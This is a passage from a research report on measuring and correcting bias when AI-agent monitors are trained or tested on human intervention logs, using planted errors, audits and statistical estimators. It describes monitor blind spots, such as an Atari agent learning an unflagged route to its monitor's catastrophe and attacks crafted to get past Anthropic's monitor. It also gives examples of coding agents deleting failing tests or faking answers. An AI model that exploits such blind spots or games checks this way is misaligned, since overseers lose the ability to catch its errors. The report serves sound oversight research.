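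This makes the problem fairly easy, because a monitor that treats every action that drew no intervention as acceptable will score all actions too low by the same factor, so it will still rank them correctly.

Differences in salience violate this assumption, and the problem also arises outside oversight. Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence*, say that the assumption seldom holds in practice. They give the example of security blocklists, which tend to contain widely known types of malicious data.

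Some kinds of bias can leave the ranking unchanged. Bekker and Davis describe a case in which people label a positive less often the more it resembles a negative. Detection propensity then rises with the probability of an error, so the more probable error always gets the higher score. This would describe overseers who overlook only borderline cases. But the timetable defect was hard to notice even though it wasn't borderline. It broke a stated requirement of the task, and most people would have agreed that it was an error if somebody had pointed it out.

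Dividing each score by e(x) would correct it, as with raw counts of errors, but e(x) can't be determined from the log. If overseers stop 6.4% of timetable edits, it could be because 6.4% are wrong and overseers catch them all, or because 80% are wrong and overseers catch 8% of those. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, note that a model that assumes people label every positive always fits such data perfectly, even when that assumption is false.

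Their own method estimates the error rates and the propensities together, but the developer has to know which features affect whether people label an example. There should also be some examples at every level of propensity that are certain to be positive, including among those that are hardest to notice. An intervention log is unlikely to supply these.

Kumagai and colleagues instead use people's confidence in the positives they label. Suppose overseers stop 8% of actions like x, and those who stop them are rightly 80% confident that the action is an error. The detection propensity is then 8/80, or 10%, so each of these interventions should count as ten errors. Kumagai and colleagues prove that their approach can still find the best ranking when people are consistently over- or underconfident, as long as their confidence ranks the actions correctly. *PUe* (2026) also gives more weight to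 labeled examples with a low propensity, but estimates the propensity with a neural network.

Like scaling up raw counts, weighting can't recover errors that nobody ever stops. Weighting also assumes that the recorded features explain which examples get labeled. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) points out that even this weaker assumption fails when labeling depends on something the data omits. An overseer's fatigue could easily be such a factor.

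### How a test can favour the worse monitor

Suppose an agent makes 200 errors and overseers catch 100 of them. A monitor flags 90 of the errors that overseers caught and 20 of those they missed. If the developer counts only the errors that drew an intervention, the monitor's recall, the share of errors it flags, is 90%. Its true recall is 110 out of 200, or 55%. The developer would also count the 20 flags on missed errors as false alarms, although these are the errors overseers most needed help catching.

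The comparison below adds a second monitor, which is better at finding what people miss. Precision is the share of a monitor's flags that are correct:

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged errors that overseers caught | 90 | 60 |
| Flagged errors that overseers missed | 20 | 80 |
| Flagged acceptable actions | 30 | 30 |
| Recall, scored against interventions | 90% | 60% |
| True recall | 55% | 70% |
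| Precision, scored against interventions | 64% | 35% |
| True precision | 79% | 82% |

Monitor B is better on both measures, but a developer who relied on interventions would rate monitor A higher on both. Likewise, if Anthropic had scored its monitor against the testers' decisions, the 800 dangerous commands that the testers approved and the monitor blocked would have counted as false alarms.

If overseers caught a random sample of errors, measured recall would be about right, because a monitor would flag the same share of caught and missed errors. Precision would still look too low. *Assessing binary classifiers using only positive and unlabeled data* (2015) notes that researchers sometimes treat every unlabeled test case as negative, and shows how to calculate bounds on the false-alarm rate instead.

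Testing a monitor against human interventions can make it look better than it is when people notice some errors more easily than others. Performance is often summarized by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random error gets a higher score than a random acceptable action. According to *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2017), treating unlabeled cases as negative makes the AUC too low. That is right if the labeled errors are typical of all errors, but the AUC can be too high if they are the most noticeable ones. Suppose a monitor scores every error people caught above every acceptable action, and scores the errors they missed no differently from acceptable actions. If people caught half the errors, its true AUC is 0.75, halfway between perfect and chance, but a test that counts the missed errors as acceptable actions would give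 it an AUC of 1.

Anthropic's early test of its auto mode monitor may have had a milder version of this problem. The monitor is a language model that follows written rules about what to block, so it did not simply imitate overseers. But Anthropic measured how many dangerous actions it missed by using 52 from real sessions that an employee had refused or that had been discovered afterwards. The monitor missed 17% of them. The test could not include actions that nobody ever noticed, and the monitor may miss a larger share of those. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the monitor and decide what information to show it, so their selection may have influenced the design as well.

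Past approvals can mislead a monitor even if nobody trains it on them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented, for example because the user had approved a similar action earlier. If people approve requests by reflex, such a monitor may treat those approvals as permission for something worse.

### Labels from people watching live

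In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) made an early attempt to train a monitor to take over from a human overseer. They used three Atari games and chose one outcome in each to count as a catastrophe, such as dying on the first level of Road Runner. A new agent learned each game while one of the researchers watched every frame and blocked any action that was about to cause a catastrophe. After about four and a half hours, they trained a monitor to imitate the researcher's decisions. The monitor took over once it performed well on decisions they had kept out of its training.

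The researchers made the overseer's job easier by slowing the games down and choosing catastrophes that a player could avoid at the last moment, so nobody had to trace a failure back to a much earlier mistake. Under these conditions, the monitor prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders.

In Road Runner, the monitor worked well at first but failed after 16 million frames. The agent could earn more points by dying at a certain moment and repeating the first level than by moving on to the second. The monitor blocked the usual way of doing this, but through exploration the agent eventually found another: running along the top of the screen and waiting in the corner for the coyote. The monitor didn't classify this as dangerous, and deaths became almost as common as without oversight. A monitor's blind spot can do more harm than its average miss rate suggests, because an agent that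 is still learning may find the blind spot and keep using it.

Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames of training data. After they retrained the monitor, the death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight. This was a before-and-after comparison, so retraining alone might explain part of the improvement. Still, the twentyfold drop suggests that a few wrong labels can make a monitor much less effective, even in a simple game with attentive overseers.

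The monitor had seemed ready when judged against the human labels, but the researchers could see the failure because the game records every death, whether or not a person or monitor noticed the danger. To find wrong labels, the researchers reviewed recordings of play and looked for frames where the monitor disagreed with the overseer. This can catch an occasional slip, but probably not a danger the overseer missed every time, because the monitor would have learned to miss it too.

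Labels also become more expensive as the agent improves. Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time as

time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, this came to 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted only about one per 100,000 observations, so collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days. That assumes the overseer catches every attempt. An overseer who caught 44% of them, like the overseer of the improved agent in the earlier example, would need about 250 days.

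### Labels made with hindsight

Instead of relying on interventions made during a run, a developer can have someone label the agent's actions after it ends. The labeler is under no time pressure and can see where each action led. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) cites an analysis of 1,184 failed runs by command-line agents that shows why this hindsight matters. Half of the runs had gone decisively wrong by step 7 and were beyond recovery by around step 12, but the first visible failure came only around step 16. An overseer who waited for visible trouble would often have acted too late, and a monitor trained on those interventions could learn to intervene too late as well.

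Zhao and colleagues trained HiSentinel, a monitor for coding agents, on labels made with hindsight. They gave recordings of software work to GPT-5.5, an OpenAI language model. The recordings included what the agent did after each action and how the task ended. GPT-5.5 labeled selected actions as ones to allow, to send back to the agent with advice, or to pause until a person answers a question.

Human auditors then rejected 570 (25.3%) of the 2,252 interventions that GPT-5.5 had proposed, most often because the agent could recover from the flaw, the agent was already fixing it, or the pause came before any outside information was needed. Seeing the outcome is evidently not enough to tell whether an intervention was worthwhile.

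The monitor has to decide without seeing what happens next. The researchers therefore trained a large "teacher" model that was given the later events, and used its judgments to help train small models that were given only the task, the history and the proposed action.

The researchers tested the monitor on 50 programming tasks. The coding agent Qwen3-Coder solved 15 alone and 22 with the larger version of HiSentinel, gaining eight tasks and losing one. The researchers judged 109 of the monitor's 242 interventions to be helpful, 106 neutral and 27 harmful. The number of tasks solved is better evidence than agreement with GPT-5.5's labels would be, because it was determined by the benchmark's own tests.

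It is less clear how much the teacher's hindsight contributed. The agent solved 22 tasks with the monitor whose teacher had hindsight, 18 with one whose teacher could not see the future, and 17 with one trained on the same labels without a teacher. But reusing earlier calculations, which changed few of the monitor's decisions, also reduced the total from 22 to 18, so a difference of four or five tasks could be noise.

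Labels made with hindsight also miss some errors. The audit concentrated on proposed interventions, so it removed false alarms but was not designed to find errors that GPT-5.5 had marked as fine. A developer who reviews only an overseer's interventions will likewise not see the errors the overseer let pass. The recorded outcome helps a labeler find an error only if the error affects that outcome. For example, if no test covers back-to-back classes, a run that ends with the faulty timetable code looks like a success. The labeler may also overlook the same faults as the agent, particularly if both are language models trained on similar data.

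Knowing the outcome can also make a labeler too harsh. A reasonable action may look like a mistake because the run later failed for another reason. The recording shows only what happened without an intervention, so the labeler has to guess what would have happened with one. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their labels as informed judgments rather than measured differences between outcomes.

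Labels about task completion can also miss harmful actions. GPT-5.5 had to decide whether an intervention would help the agent finish the task, which is sensible for a monitor meant to raise the completion rate. But an agent can finish a task while copying customer data to the wrong place, and stopping it might not make completion more likely. A developer who wants a safety monitor would have to ask the labeler about harm as well.

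Reviewing the recording afterward should usually produce better labels than live interventions for errors whose consequences appear later in the recording. It removes the delay between the mistake and the label, and the labeler can reread anything unclear. It helps much less with errors that leave no trace in the recording. The one advantage of live interventions is that they show what the user objected to at the time.

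### When the user's reaction is the right target

Sometimes a developer does want to predict what the user would do. Whether an agent was wrong to book a 6 a.m. flight, for example, depends on whether the user minds getting up early. In such cases, the user's objection is much better evidence than an outside expert's opinion.

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict, at each step, whether a person working with a web-browsing agent would intervene. They built a data set for this called CowCorpus, which contains 400 recordings of 20 people using the agent. Half of the recordings are of standard tasks and half are of tasks the participants chose themselves.

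People intervened to correct errors, free a stuck agent, or prevent a mistake they expected. They also took over when a website was too awkward for the agent, or when the agent had ignored a preference, sometimes one they hadn't mentioned until they saw the agent go against it. A monitor trained to predict all of these interventions would be a poor detector of errors even if its predictions were perfect.

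The best model at predicting when people would intervene, a version of Google's Gemma trained on the recordings, was right about 85.3% of the 251 test steps. Always predicting no intervention would have been just as accurate, because people intervened at only 37 of those steps. The model correctly predicted 8 of the 37 interventions and raised 8 false alarms.

The choice of data also suited predicting interventions better than finding errors. The researchers left out a group of users whose recordings contained no interventions, because there was nothing to predict. Participants could try a task up to three times and choose which attempt to submit. An error detector would need examples from both the users who never intervened and the attempts that weren't submitted, since either could contain mistakes.

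The researchers then built a version of the agent that asked for help only when a model predicted that the user would probably intervene. Sixteen people used it and rated it 36.8% higher on average than users had rated the original agent. Twelve of the 16 had never used the original, so most of the comparison is between different people. The participants may also have liked the new version mainly because it interrupted them less. Even so, Guo and colleagues provide some evidence that predicting interventions can help an agent ask at moments that suit the user, which is a reasonable goal.

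A developer who wants to predict both preferences and errors could ask users why they intervened, train one model on their preferences, and train a separate monitor for errors on other labels. The preference model could determine when an agent asks the user about a flight time. But if it also determined when the agent asks about payments, the agent would not ask about a payment the user would have approved, even if the payment went to a fraudulent website.

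## How can missed errors be counted and the data corrected?

Intervention logs alone don't show whether an agent makes few errors or its overseer catches few of them. If a log contains 80 confirmed errors, the agent may have made 100 errors, of which the overseer caught 80%, or 1,000, of which the overseer caught 8%.

Let p be the prevalence of errors, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. The share of actions that draw an intervention is then

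I = pH + (1 − p)F

The log records only I. Reviewing the interventions splits I into its two parts, but that leaves two equations with three unknowns, and a longer log doesn't add a third equation. Every method of counting missed errors therefore needs either new observations or an assumption about how people behave.

### Planting errors

The most direct way to measure the hit rate is to plant errors and count how many the overseers catch. If they catch k out of n, then

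estimated hit rate = k / n

estimated real errors = confirmed hits / (k / n)

In Anthropic's experiment with a coding agent, testers blocked 143 of 1,053 planted commands, or 13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. If the same testers had also blocked 20 real dangerous commands, the agent would probably have attempted about 147 in total.

This hit rate applies only to errors like the planted ones, so a developer has to plant each kind of error separately. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) does this for AI models that review scientific manuscripts. In one kind of error, the abstract gives a 2.5-fold speed-up while the results section still gives 2.25. Other kinds reverse a conclusion or make a claim stronger than the results support. Measuring each kind takes more data. If the 1,053 commands had been split evenly among ten kinds, the margin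 of error for each would have been six or seven percentage points.

Planted errors also have to be as hard to notice as real ones. Many airports test their baggage screeners by projecting X-ray images of weapons onto images of real bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that some of these images look unrealistic because of visual artifacts or implausible scenarios. If the artifacts make the projected weapons easier to notice than real ones, the airport will overestimate how many real weapons its screeners find.

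The bias can also go the other way. Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research insert attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic's monitor missed 7% of them after improvements. Anthropic warns against treating this as the miss rate in ordinary use. The attacks were designed to get past the monitor, which made them harder to catch than typical errors. But they were also more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted, which may have made them easier to catch.

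Planting errors also makes errors more common, which can change how readily people intervene. The earlier overseer with d′ = 2 ideally catches 44% of errors when 0.2% of actions are errors and 84% when 2% are. If a developer plants enough errors to raise the share from 0.2% to 2%, and the overseer adjusts fully, the measured hit rate will be 84%. That rate is correct while the planting continues, but it is too high for logs from before the planting. If an older log contains 20 errors and the overseer caught nine, dividing nine by 0.84 gives an estimate of only about 11 errors.

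### Auditing silence

A developer can also pick actions at random from those that drew no intervention and have someone examine them carefully. If the auditor finds errors in a share s of them, then

estimated misses = s × number of actions that drew no intervention

This needs no assumption about which errors overseers notice, but it takes a lot of work because most silence is harmless. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a paper on reviewing AI models' answers before release, gives a formula for the share of errors among unreviewed answers. Applied to oversight, it becomes

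s = p(1 − H) / (1 − I)

Suppose 2% of actions are errors, and the overseer catches half of them and intervenes on 3.2% of all actions. Then s, the share of errors among the actions the overseer let through, is 0.02 × 0.5 / 0.968, or about 1%.

The table shows how many actions an auditor would have to examine when 1% of silence hides an error:

| Goal | Actions to audit |
|---|---|
| A 95% chance of finding at least one error | 299 |
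| Ten errors on average | 1,000 |
| An estimate within half a percentage point | About 1,500 |
| An estimate within 0.2 percentage points | About 9,500 |

The first row comes from solving 0.99ⁿ = 0.05. The last two use the usual 95% margin of error, 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n). At five minutes per action, the smallest of these audits would take 25 hours and the largest about 800.

Auditing only the interventions, which are few and easy to check, can mislead developers about how many errors were missed. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) shows this with a language model that labeled 35,618 job postings as remote or not. About 95% of the postings it labeled remote really were, judging by their text, so a check of those labels would have found few errors. But the model had missed 55% of the postings that employers had marked as remote.

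The misses were hard to find because they were spread among the postings the model had not flagged, which made up 93% of the total. Farahat calculates that a random sample of 250 postings would contain only about 18 misses. Readers also checked 336 of the 28,500 unflagged postings that contained no remote-work keyword, and found no remote jobs. When n checks find nothing, the true rate is probably below 3/n, which here is 0.9%, so those 28,500 postings could still have included up to about 250 remote jobs.

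The model also tended to catch remote jobs when a short posting announced at the top that they were remote, and to miss them when a long posting mentioned it once. The missed jobs paid more, so an analysis based on the labels understated the pay gap between remote and other jobs by nearly 40%, an error that labeling more postings would not have fixed.

An auditor can make better use of limited time by sampling some kinds of action more heavily. Each error found then counts as 1/π errors, where π is the chance that the audit would include that action. Suppose 10,000 actions drew no intervention. Of these, 1,000 involved payments and hide 80 errors, and the other 9,000 hide 20. The table compares three ways of dividing 500 audits:

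| Payment actions audited | Other actions audited | Errors found on average | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 | About 450 | 5 | 43 |
| 400 | 100 | 32 | 43 |
| 200 | 300 | 17 | 30 |

The first row is a simple random sample. Concentrating the audit on payments finds six times as many errors, which is useful for training an agent or monitor, but the estimated total is no more accurate. Each audited action outside payments then represents 90 actions, so each error found there adds 90 to the estimate. The last row samples each group in proportion to its size multiplied by how much its members vary, which is a standard rule for estimating a total.

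*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that the image-sharing platform Pinterest runs every day. It samples content more heavily if many people saw it or if a model scores it as risky, then corrects for this with the same kind of weights. A small minimum weight gives all content some chance of selection, including content the model scores as safe, so the audit can find violations the model misses.

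An audit's accuracy depends on its auditors. Farahat's two readers, one of them a language model, agreed on only 67% to 73% of postings before they settled their differences. They disagreed mostly because they defined remote work differently. The human reader's judgments also seemed to depend more on pay when the salary was visible. Auditors of an agent's work should likewise not see whether the overseer intervened, as this could influence their judgment. Even then, they may miss some of the same errors the overseer missed.

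### Comparing two reviewers

If two reviewers examine the same actions independently, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals, and software engineers use it to decide whether a document needs more inspection. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) explains that few defects probably remain if the inspectors mostly found the same ones.

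If the reviewers find n₁ and n₂ errors, and m of these are the same, then

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

The formula assumes that the second reviewer catches the same share of all errors as of the errors the first reviewer caught. That share is m/n₁, so dividing n₂ by it gives the total number of errors.

Anthropic's experiment can test this method because the true number of dangerous commands is known. With the testers and the monitor as the two reviewers, the estimate is 143 × 937 / 137, or 978, compared with a true total of 1,053.

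The 7% error in the total matters because the method is meant to estimate what both reviewers missed. Together they blocked 943 commands, so the estimate implies that 35 got past both, but the true number was 110.

The estimate is too low because the two sets of detections overlapped more than they would have by chance. The monitor blocked 96% of the commands that testers blocked, but 88% of those they approved. If the detections had been independent, a difference this large would arise in about one experiment in 200. Presumably some commands looked more dangerous than others to both the testers and the monitor.

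The estimate would have been much further off if the monitor had not caught nearly everything. The earlier example had 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones. If two reviewers each catch 84% of the obvious errors and 16% of the subtle ones, each finds 100 errors, and both find about 73 of the same ones. The formula then gives a total of 137 instead of 200, which implies that about 10 errors remain when about 73 do. If the reviewers specialise in different kinds of error, the overlap is too small and the estimate is too high.

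Some versions of the method allow for these differences. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) lists four models, which differ in whether they assume that some bugs are harder to find than others and that some testers are better at finding them. But these models need more reviewers, and according to the 2014 study of software inspection, suitable estimates require at least four. The models also can't count errors that none of the reviewers could ever notice.

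Adding more AI reviewers may help less than expected. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI models judging the same items provided about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or about 5%. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. A capture–recapture estimate based on such models would greatly underestimate the number of errors that all of them missed.

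### Correcting the overall rate

A developer who knows the hit rate and the false-alarm rate can calculate the prevalence of errors from the intervention rate alone. Rearranging the first equation in this section gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after two researchers who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests:

p = (I − F) / (H − F)

For example, if an overseer intervenes on 3.23% of actions, catches 50% of errors and raises false alarms on 2.28% of acceptable actions, then p, the share of actions that are errors, is (3.23 − 2.28)/(50 − 2.28), or about 2%.

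When errors are rare, the result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 3% of permission prompts. Suppose they catch the same share of dangerous requests as the testers did, 13.6%. The prevalence of dangerous requests could then be almost anything up to 22%:

| Assumed false-alarm rate | Estimated share of requests that are dangerous |
|---|---|
| 0% | 22% |
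| 2% | 9% |
| 2.9% | 0.9% |
| 3% | 0% |

Measuring a false-alarm rate of 3% to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 110,000 prompts known to be harmless. With fewer, an error estimate that relies on that rate can be negative. This happened to three of four estimates for a set of film recommendations in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), because the false-alarm rate was based on only three labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative estimates to zero, which avoids an impossible number but doesn't show that there were no errors.

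A low hit rate also makes the corrected estimate unreliable, because it makes the formula's denominator small. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an AI judge that caught only about a fifth of the defects in a commercial agent's conversations. If such a judge flags 10% of turns, the true rate could be 56% with an 18% hit rate and no false alarms, or 29% with a 22% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. The paper offers this range only as a rough illustration. In one of its data sets, the judge flagged no turns at all, so the formula could not recover anything.

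Developers can often review the interventions and remove the false alarms. The estimate is then the share of actions that were confirmed hits, divided by H. Dobi and colleagues have too much content to review this way, so they monitor the false-alarm rate and apply the full correction when it reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence.

The Rogan–Gladen estimator also relies on the hit rate staying the same. If a new version of the agent makes subtler errors, the old hit rate will be too high and the estimated prevalence too low. Even a correct estimate of the total doesn't identify which actions were errors, so the developer can't use it to repair the training data.

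### Weighting each correction

To correct the data itself, a developer can give more weight to interventions on errors that people seldom catch. If errors like the one behind intervention i have detection propensity eᵢ, the intervention gets the weight

wᵢ = 1/eᵢ

This is called inverse-propensity weighting. The example below uses the coding agent that sometimes deletes a failing test or fakes an answer. It adds a third error, damaging a file that the overseer never opens. Each occurs 100 times:

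| Error | Detection propensity | Interventions | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the test | 60% | 60 | 1.67 | 100 |
| Faking the answer | 5% | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Damaging an unopened file | 0% | 0 | Undefined | 0 |

The weights recover the first two counts but not the third, because there are no interventions to weight.

Weighting can greatly improve training on the errors that people sometimes catch. In the earlier example, penalising every intervention equally reduced faking only from 10% of tasks to 8.8%. With these weights, deleting the test and faking the answer each get an average penalty of 1, and both fall below 0.1%. But suppose the agent also damaged unopened files in 10% of tasks and worked honestly in 70%. The same training would then raise file damage to about 12.5%, because the agent would replace the penalised shortcuts with more of everything else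 it does, including damaging files.

Large weights also make estimates less stable. If overseers catch 5% of faked answers, each catch gets a weight of 20. They will catch five out of 100 on average, but they could easily catch three or seven, which would make the weighted count 60 or 140. If the developer wrongly assumes they catch 10%, the count will be about 50. At a weight of 20, each false alarm counted as a faked answer adds 20 errors that never happened, so someone should check the interventions before weighting them.

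The weights in an audit have the same form, but they are much safer because the developer chooses how likely each action is to be included. The developer therefore doesn't have to estimate that probability and can keep it above zero. An audit that includes some unopened files can find errors that weighting alone could not recover, as long as the auditor recognises them.

### Choosing what to review next

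Reviewing actions at random uses most of the reviewers' time on acceptable work. *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions* (Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to choose which of an AI model's answers to send to an editor (a person or a more capable AI system), who confirms or corrects them. Choosing well is difficult because the method gets feedback only on the answers it sends for review.

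They prove that the best policy is to review an answer when

probability of an edit > α + β × cost of the review

Here α is the base threshold and β is how much it rises with review time. If α is 0.4 and β is 0.05 per minute, a one-minute review is worthwhile when the probability of an edit is above 45%, and a five-minute review when it is above 65%.

In practice, nobody knows the probabilities in advance, so a small model estimates them and learns from each round of reviews. The method raises β when the reviews would exceed the budget. It also adjusts α after each round:

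new α = max(0, α + γ × (share of reviews that found nothing − ε))

ε is the share of unnecessary reviews that the developer will tolerate, and γ controls the size of the adjustment. If too many reviews find nothing wrong, the threshold rises.

The researchers tested the method on a language model's answers to questions from four benchmarks. In each of 250 rounds, it could send up to five of ten answers for review. They compared it with asking the language model itself to choose:

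| Benchmark | Errors found by the new method | Errors found when the model chose | Reviews that found an error (new method) | Reviews that found an error (model chose) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 78% | 62% | 47% | 44% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 70% | 24% | 66% | 47% |
| PopQA (facts) | 41% | 22% | 75% | 75% |
| GPQA (science) | 64% | 31% | 59% | 45% |

Part of the improvement came from reviewing more answers. On MMLU-Pro, for example, judging by the figures, there were about 1,250 reviews with the new method and 600 when the model chose. But the new method was also usually more efficient, finding errors in a larger share of its reviews on three of the four benchmarks.

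The "editor" in these tests was the benchmark's answer key. A human who checked 200 of the answers agreed with the key's verdict on 96.5% of them. This shows that the key was a reasonable substitute for a careful editor who could see the right answer, but an overseer usually can't see it.

The method guarantees a limit on unnecessary reviews but not on missed errors, because it gets no feedback on the answers it skips. If its model wrongly gives one kind of error a low probability, the method may stop reviewing that kind and never correct the estimate. Reserving some reviews for randomly chosen answers, as in Pinterest's system, would help prevent this. The developer could also use these reviews to estimate how many errors the method misses.

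### Correcting sparse feedback

Sometimes a developer has only the reactions that users choose to give. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, try to estimate the quality of a chatbot's answers from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, when dissatisfied users are more likely to respond. Let q be the share of good answers, r₊ the chance that a satisfied user responds, and r₋ the chance that a dissatisfied one does. Then

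share of answers with a thumbs-up = q × r₊

share of answers with a thumbs-down = (1 − q) × r₋

There are again two equations and three unknowns. If 5% of answers get a thumbs-up and 10% a thumbs-down, any of these would fit:

| Good answers | Satisfied users who respond | Dissatisfied users who respond |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 15% | 15% |
| 50% | 10% | 20% |
| 80% | 6% | 50% |

The researchers add a rough guess that about 7% of satisfied users respond and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to. Their Bayesian model combines these assumptions with the data to calculate a range of plausible values for q. It groups conversations by topic and lets both figures vary between topics. The model is hierarchical, so its estimates for topics with few ratings also use data from other topics.

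To test it, they took about 10,000 chatbot answers that GPT-4 had scored, counted 62.5% of them as good, and simulated users who rated only some of them. In the main test, dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to leave a rating as satisfied ones. The average rating put the share of good answers at 26%, an error of 36 percentage points. Inverse-propensity weighting by topic gave 38%, an error of 25 points, and the full model gave 55%, an error of 8 points.

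Weighting did poorly because it adjusted for differences between topics, but much of the bias came from differences between satisfied and dissatisfied users within each topic. Similarly, weighting interventions by file type will not correct the bias if overseers miss the subtle errors in every type.

The researchers repeated the simulation 50 times, and the full model's 95% range included the true value every time. But the range was typically about 40 percentage points wide, which made it easier to include the true value. In the main test, it ran from 38% to 72%, so a developer could not use it to determine whether most answers were good.

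The model's assumptions also suited the simulation unusually well. The simulated response rates for satisfied users ranged from 2% to 12% and averaged exactly 7%, the rate the model assumed. With weaker assumptions about response rates, a similar model was off by 32 points. When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to respond, the full model corrected for a bias that didn't exist and was off by 12.5 points, compared with 2.5 for the plain average.

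Morandi and Viswanathan suggest setting the assumptions from the ratings, by supposing that about half of all answers are good. If 5% of answers get a thumbs-up and 10% get a thumbs-down, this implies that dissatisfied users are twice as likely to respond as satisfied ones. If 80% of the answers were good, dissatisfied users would be eight times as likely to respond. The method allows for some error in the guess, but probably not an error that large.

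An overseer with only a stop button provides even less information, because they can't give a thumbs-up. Only the second equation can then be used, with r₋ as the overseer's hit rate. A developer who has measured the hit rate with planted errors can solve it directly. If the developer has to guess the hit rate, the accuracy of the answer depends on the accuracy of the guess.

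## Which ways of organising oversight change what gets noticed?

An organisation can change when overseers rest, how often they encounter errors, who else checks the work and which actions they see. The best-tested measures mostly make overseers more willing to intervene. This usually leads overseers to catch more errors but also raise more false alarms, and it does little to help them notice kinds of error they aren't looking for.

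### Breaks and rotation

European rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray review to guard against the vigilance decrement. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) tested this limit in a 60-minute simulation with professional screeners. One group took ten-minute breaks after 20 minutes of screening and the other worked straight through. Performance did not fall in either group.

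*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), the largest study of breaks in real work, analysed how 360 experts in England read screening mammograms from 1.07 million women. The experts chose when to rest. Just after a break of at least 20 minutes, they recalled 4.66% of women for further tests and spent 74 seconds on each case. By the 200th woman after the break, they recalled 3.24% and spent 55 seconds on each case. The share of cancers they caught did not measurably change.

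A break therefore seems to lower the criterion without changing sensitivity. Most of the extra recalls after a break were false alarms, so Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting readers work for as long as they choose. But their data don't rule out a small loss of detections, because the confidence interval includes a fall of about a fifth in the odds of catching a cancer over 200 cases. In a similar Norwegian study, detected cancers fell by 5% over the first 100 cases while false alarms fell by 19%.

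The new bias in intervention data is that an intervention's meaning depends on when the overseer last rested. If a coding agent always sets up a project first and publishes it last, overseers who start fresh will raise most of their false alarms during setup. An agent trained on the record could learn to treat setup as suspect. In one arm of the English trial, two experts read each batch in opposite orders, so one expert read late in the batch the cases that the other had read while fresh. A developer could get around this bias in a similar way, by varying the order in which overseers review finished tasks.

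Rotation moves people between tasks before they tire of one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends rotation and enforced breaks, but it is a position paper and includes no trial of either. Rotation may also introduce a bias, because people who have just watched a reliable agent tend to be slow to object to the next one.

### Planting errors to keep people looking

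Planted errors can raise an overseer's hit rate as well as measure it. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect, and according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one helped people find rare targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes that remedy. People searched 1,000 simulated X-rays of luggage, 2% of which contained a target, and got no feedback. Ten bursts of 40 images were interspersed with these. Half the images in the bursts contained a target, and people were told whether they were right.

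With the bursts, people missed rare targets no more often than common ones. But they also raised more false alarms, and their d′ stayed about the same, so the bursts had lowered their criterion. In later experiments with airport screeners and with specialists who check cells for cervical cancer, bursts also raised d′. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that the screeners' improvement carried over when threats became rare again. The improvement may not last long, since Chen and Howe estimate that a burst's effect lasts a few dozen trials.

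An alternative is to scatter planted targets through the work. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked people to find a T or an O among 24 letters and tracked their eyes. With planted targets, the hit rate for the other targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no measurable change in false alarms. People looked first at letters that resembled the kind of target planted most often, because the planting had made its features stand out more. They didn't examine more letters before giving up.

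In another of their experiments, every planted target was of one kind, and people got better at finding only that kind. If a developer plants deleted tests but never faked answers, overseers will probably catch more deleted tests and no more faked answers, which will make the record more distorted than before.

Airports test screeners in much the same way with projected weapons, a method called threat image projection, and tell them afterwards which weapons were fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of the resulting images. They judged that 34% contained a visible artifact or an implausible scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for weapons among loose items in a tray and 8% for weapons inside a bag. Screeners might learn to look for the artifacts instead of the weapons. Planted coding defects could have the same problem if one person writes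 them all in a recognisable style. The log also has to mark them as planted, or the developer will train the agent on mistakes it never made.

### A second overseer

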